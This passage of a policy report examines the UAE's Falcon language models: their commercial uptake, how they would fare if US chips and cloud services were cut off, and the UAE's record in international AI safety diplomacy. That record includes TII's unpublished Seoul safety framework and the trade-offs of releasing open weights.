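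The department called this a pilot, and its announcement set no target for accuracy, cost or number of users. The announcement shows only that one Abu Dhabi government body agreed to try a model from another. Results from the service would be the best evidence of whether Falcon was better than the alternatives and whether TAMM kept using it.

By 2025 AI71 was selling AI agents and other products to businesses, some of them through Amazon's online marketplace. Amazon's announcement quoted AI71's Chiara Marcati calling the partnership a way to expand abroad, but named no customers. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said the partnership would put "UAE technology on the map in a market dominated by a few legacy players". Nikoo later announced in *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* that Amazon's customers could use six Falcon-H1 models.

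Falcon's availability through Amazon does not show that customers use it. The arrangement also weakens part of the case for independence, because a bank that pays Amazon to run Falcon, instead of running it on its own machines, can lose the service if Amazon withdraws it. But few organisations would use Falcon if they had to buy and manage the hardware themselves, so TII has good commercial reasons to accept the arrangement.

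According to Ata, a World Bank report ranks the UAE among the top ten countries for use of ChatGPT, an American product, relative to its number of internet users. The same report counts the UAE among a small group of countries making progress in building advanced models from scratch, and describes TII as one of the world's leading developers of open models.

These findings are compatible, because the UAE both builds models and imports them. By the standards of the 2031 strategy, which put using AI ahead of building it, wide use of ChatGPT is a success. It gives less support to officials who say the UAE produces AI as well as consuming it. The ranking does not directly compare ChatGPT, a finished service for the public, with Falcon, which is mainly a component for developers. But it does show that residents rely on a foreign model even though the UAE has its own.

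The government has worked with American suppliers too. In September 2023, two months before the TAMM announcement, G42 and Microsoft said they would offer the UAE a "sovereign cloud", as Al Khatib notes. Falcon also competes with Jais and K2 Think for the role of national model. K2 Think, a reasoning model that Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released in 2025, began as an adaptation of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting Qwen2.5 was a quick way to get a strong model, but it is weaker evidence than Falcon that the UAE can build one from scratch.

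On usage, TII can fairly reply that anyone can download an open model and run it privately without telling the developer, so Falcon probably has users that nobody can count. This makes it hard to show that Falcon has failed to find a market, but it is not evidence that Falcon has succeeded. TII and AI71 could provide better evidence by publishing figures for their paying customers.

### If the chips and the cloud stopped tomorrow

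Suppose the United States ended chip exports to the UAE and American companies closed their cloud services to Emirati customers, but chips already in Emirati hands kept working and TII had copies of its models, data and software on machines in the country. AI71's sales through Amazon would stop, Emirati users would lose ChatGPT, and any government service that ran on an American cloud would stop working.

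The models would survive, and most would be easy to run. The table compares what it takes to run four of them with what it took to train them. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how long TII would need to train each one again if it owned 384 A100s, the number used to train Falcon 40B. The estimate assumes each chip would perform about 151 trillion calculations a second, the speed Malartic and colleagues measured in the main stage of Falcon 2's training.

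| Model | Enough to run it | Chips that trained it | Time to retrain on 384 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B (2023) | A personal computer with Apple's M2 chip | 384 A100s | About 2 weeks |
| Falcon 2 11B (2024) | One Nvidia A10 | 1,024 to 1,280 A100s | At least 10 weeks |
| Falcon 40B (2023) | About 80 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone | 384 A100s | About 7 weeks |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Eight large A100s | Up to 4,096 A100s | About 2 years |

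Newer models would also keep working. Intel has run the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon 3 on ordinary server processors, producing each token in under a twentieth of a second. The largest Falcon-H1 model needs about 68 gigabytes for its parameters at standard precision, which fits on one large AI chip. Zuo and colleagues also released compressed versions. A hospital could therefore keep its own Falcon assistant running. Serving the whole population at once would take many more machines, which could not be replaced from the usual suppliers.

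TII could probably also go on adapting its models. Teaching an existing model a new dialect or task takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Almazrouei and colleagues could train experimental models of 1 to 3 billion parameters in one night to a few days with 32 to 64 A100s. TII could also keep using its open-source training software, because existing copies would work without anyone's permission. Chaabane and colleagues trained Falcon-H1R with open-source tools, to which they contributed improvements, and NVIDIA describes similar contributions by TII to Megatron Core, NVIDIA's open-source training software.

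Replacing the models with much better ones would be the hard part. With only 384 A100s, TII could build a new small model in a few months, but one on the scale of Falcon 180B would be out of date before it was finished. TII would be in a much better position if G42 had received a large share of its approved GB300s and lent them to it. Each is several times faster than an A100, so a few thousand could repeat the training of Falcon 180B within weeks. US rules would forbid the loan without a licence, although after a complete break Abu Dhabi might see little reason to obey them.

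Emirati organisations could still use the copies of Qwen or Llama they had already downloaded, just as they could still use Falcon, and the best Chinese open models are more capable than Falcon. In this emergency Falcon's main value would be the team behind it, which knows how to prepare data and train a model from scratch, provided that its foreign members stayed. To train large models for long, the team would need new chips, and the obvious supplier would be China, whose hardware G42 gave up in order to buy American chips.

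## The UAE in international AI safety diplomacy

The UAE was hosting talks on the governance of AI five years before TII released the first Falcon model. Objective 8 of the 2031 strategy covers domestic rules, but much of it concerns work with other countries. In it, the UAE government claimed "the ambition to take a leading role in the development of responsible AI". It expected to contribute by telling governments that were discussing AI in the abstract what had happened in its own pilot projects.

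The first event was the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, held on 10 February 2018 during the World Government Summit in Dubai. The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), a press release from a think tank that helped organise it, describes almost 100 participants discussing subjects such as AI in healthcare, finance and the law. The organisers wanted a roadmap that countries around the world would eventually adopt. For 2019, the AI Office planned a second roundtable with UNESCO, the OECD and the engineers' association IEEE.

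### The panel the UAE wanted

The strategy's most ambitious diplomatic plan was for an intergovernmental panel on AI. In March 2018 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had proposed an equivalent for AI of the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for the world's governments. The UAE offered to help France create the panel and hoped it would provide a framework for future regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner".

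France went ahead with Canada instead. The two countries announced an International Panel on AI in June 2018. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada tasked the panel with writing reports and assessments, gave it no powers of enforcement, and did not mention the UAE. *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, an article in Science|Business, traces the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in June 2020, back to that plan. The partnership's founders were 14 countries and the EU, but not the UAE. They appealed to "our shared democratic values" in the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2020). That may help to explain the absence of the UAE, a federation of monarchies, though the founders also said they looked forward to working with other interested countries.

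The United Nations has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is closer to Macron's idea. Aletihad (2026) reported that the panel would present its first report at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Days before the meeting, the panel warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand it or governments could regulate it, according to The National (2026). At the opening session, Al Olama asked for a "cautiously optimistic" view, said that AI must be accessible to the many to avoid becoming tyrannical, and called for an independent judiciary to help institutions like the UN shape AI.

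### What the Bletchley Declaration asks for

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UAE was among the 28 countries that, with the EU, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were most worried about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

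The Bletchley Declaration imposes no specific obligations. Governments "resolve" to cooperate on research and build risk-based policies, but the policies may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Duncan's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* states that the process would commit developers to measure and mitigate the effects of their work, but the text only "encourages" them to be open about their plans for doing so. The declaration sets no test for models and no penalties, and a government that signed it could leave its laws unchanged without being in breach.

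Al Olama represented the UAE. Duncan's report pictures him with Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, but does not quote him, and neither the report nor the declaration mentions Falcon. Falcon 180B had led the main ranking of open models two months earlier, which would have been a good reason to invite the UAE, but Britain might well have invited a country with an AI minister anyway. GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* reports his argument at Davos the following January that countries cannot regulate AI in silos and that officials must understand the technology before they regulate it. The declaration fits that position, since it mainly calls for research and cooperation.

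### From safety to opportunity

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the UAE's most visible contribution came from its developers TII and G42, which made their own safety promises. The Paris summit of February 2025 had a wider agenda. *The UAE and France are pioneering the future of AI* (2025), an opinion article published in The National on the summit's opening day, described a vision shared by the two countries that combined business opportunities with ethical and regulatory questions.

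Severe risks had become a smaller part of the discussion by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The UAE, the United States and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed the final declaration, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven pillars, alongside others such as economic growth and AI for science. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with New Delhi's emphasis on voluntary measures led by industry. On security risks, the signatories agreed only that deepening their understanding "remains important", Aletihad (2026) reported. The United States could sign even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

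The UAE gained a larger role at the New Delhi summit. It will co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva and host the 2028 summit, according to the state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that Switzerland's president described the UAE more modestly, as a partner for the Geneva summit, which will focus on international law.

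In the same year the UAE joined several agreements outside the summits:

- In January it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, as Computer Weekly reported.
- In June it was one of 35 signatories of a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.
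- On 10 November The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported its support for a French text on children's safety.
- Six days later Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported that it had joined the United States and eight other countries in an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology.

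The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) supported "checkpoints" in AI tools that would let governments verify compliance with ethical standards, and international rules to hold states accountable for AI meant to harm or destabilise other nations. The June 2026 statement, by contrast, leans towards lighter regulation. The UAE appears to be keeping good relations with several camps, although a government could also hold both positions by being strict with hostile states and lenient with companies. Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026) concludes that the UAE's balancing between the United States and China has widened its strategic options but lost it some political trust.

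The UAE does not belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group that does the most technical work. The network was founded in 2024, and its members are public bodies that study how to test advanced AI. Its new, longer name refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists institutes in nine countries and the EU. Kenya is one of the nine, so a country does not have to be rich or have a leading AI company to take part. When members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed joint guidance for outside evaluators, and the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France had each written about an unsolved problem in testing. This work is close to the practical contribution that objective 8 of the UAE's strategy promised.

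### TII's missing safety framework

TII's promises in Seoul were much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. On 21 May 2024, TII and 15 other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to assess its frontier models for severe risks, including before release, and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable. It also agreed to explain how it would keep a model below the thresholds and what it would do if the model reached them. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or release the model. Signatories promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

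The commitments were voluntary, but the British government emphasized the UAE's part in them. In its press release, it named TII and the Chinese company Zhipu before giving the full list of companies, and stressed that companies from China and the UAE had agreed not to release models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

Neither TII nor Zhipu had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation group METR. Ten of the 16 original signatories had published one. Mistral AI and Inflection AI had not, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. G42 had kept its promise. METR (2025) counted its Frontier AI Safety Framework among twelve such policies in March 2025. TII may have published a framework since December 2025,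 but there is no clear public evidence that it has.

G42 is also based in Abu Dhabi and had the same deadline, so it is hard to blame local conditions. METR does not endorse the frameworks it lists, so G42's listing is evidence that it published a policy but not of the policy's quality.

TII publishes many test results for Falcon, but its technical reports concentrate on abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and programming. Publishing these results meets part of the Seoul promise, since signatories also agreed to report what their models can and cannot do. A high mathematics score does not show whether a model would help someone plan a cyberattack, or what result would have led TII to withhold it. The acceptable-use policy in TII's licences sets rules for users and is not a test of the model.

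Signatories also agreed to take account of tests by their home governments and outside evaluators, and to share with those governments, where appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. Such scrutiny can add an independent check on a private company. TII belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so a review by Emirati officials would be less independent. The UAE also has no institute in the international network that could do the testing.

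### Is Falcon frontier AI?

TII could argue that it has not broken its promise. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, which they define much as the Bletchley Declaration does. Falcon was less capable than GPT-4 when TII signed, and the models TII has released since are small. On a literal reading, TII had no models that a framework needed to cover.

This describes Falcon correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with TII's own claims that Falcon 180B was one of the world's three best language models and that a much smaller model had "frontier-level" reasoning. The commitments would apply to Falcon if those claims were accurate. If they were exaggerated, TII joined a group of frontier developers without being one, and the British government was wrong to present TII's signature as an important restraint on dangerous AI.

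TII could also have published a short framework explaining why its current models fall below the frontier and what result would change that. METR has written an example for developers in this situation, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". Although the small size of TII's models justifies a brief framework, it is a poor reason to have none, because writing one would take a laboratory of TII's size very little work.

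National policy does not fill the gap. The UAE adopted an AI charter in July 2024, according to KPMG's *The future of AI governance*. The twelve principles in the government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* include safety, human oversight and accountability. The government wants all AI systems to meet "the highest safety standards" and encourages people to modify or remove those that pose risks. The published summary does not specify the standards, who checks compliance or what happens to a developer that fails to meet them. The government's September 2024 foreign policy paper lists the country's international memberships at length, but mentions neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the promises TII and G42 had made four months earlier.

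### Commitment or cheap prestige?

There is a good case for taking the UAE's diplomacy seriously. It was organising international discussions in 2018, when few governments were interested. It also brought two developers into the Seoul commitments, as many as the host, South Korea, and more than any other country except the United States. Safety promises would be less useful if they covered only American and European companies, because a dangerous model can come from anywhere. Poor follow-through is also not unique to the UAE. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but three had yet to do so almost six months later, according to a report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

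The less flattering reading is that the UAE has gained standing and access from its signatures while doing very little in return. It will host a world summit although its main public laboratory missed the deadline set at an earlier one. Officials also speak openly about the value of being trusted, particularly by the United States, which controls the supply of chips. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presents the country as a "trusted global partner". In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, writes that the two countries have built trust one agreement at a time.

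The UAE can want access to chips and still be sincerely interested in safety, and most governments attend summits partly for commercial reasons. On the evidence so far, the UAE has done more to host meetings and sign statements than to test models, with G42's framework the main exception. The 2028 summit gives the government a reason to do better, since it will be awkward to ask other countries' developers to keep their promises if TII has not kept its own.

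### Does openness make Falcon safer?

Hacid's argument that outside users help to test and improve TII's models also applies to safety. Anyone who downloads Falcon can look for faults without asking permission, and researchers can study its parameters. The trouble over testing at Bletchley supports this argument, because a government institute can examine Falcon without TII's cooperation. Leaders elsewhere in Abu Dhabi also favour openness. When G42 joined an alliance started by Nvidia in July 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

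The objection to open release is that TII cannot recall the weights. A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can block a user, correct a fault or switch the model off. TII can publish a corrected Falcon, but people can keep the old version and train it not to refuse dangerous requests. The charter's advice to remove risky systems is therefore of little use for an open model, because copies would remain on other people's computers after TII took Falcon off its website. Outside testing also comes too late if it begins only after release.

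The risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model adds to those already available. Today's Falcon models are well behind the best open models from China, so an attacker would have better options, and the benefits of open release probably outweigh the risks. That could change if TII again built a model near the frontier. Before releasing the weights, it would then need to test for severe risks and decide what result would stop publication, because it could not take the weights back. Meta has released open weights and also published a safety framework, so a developer can do both.
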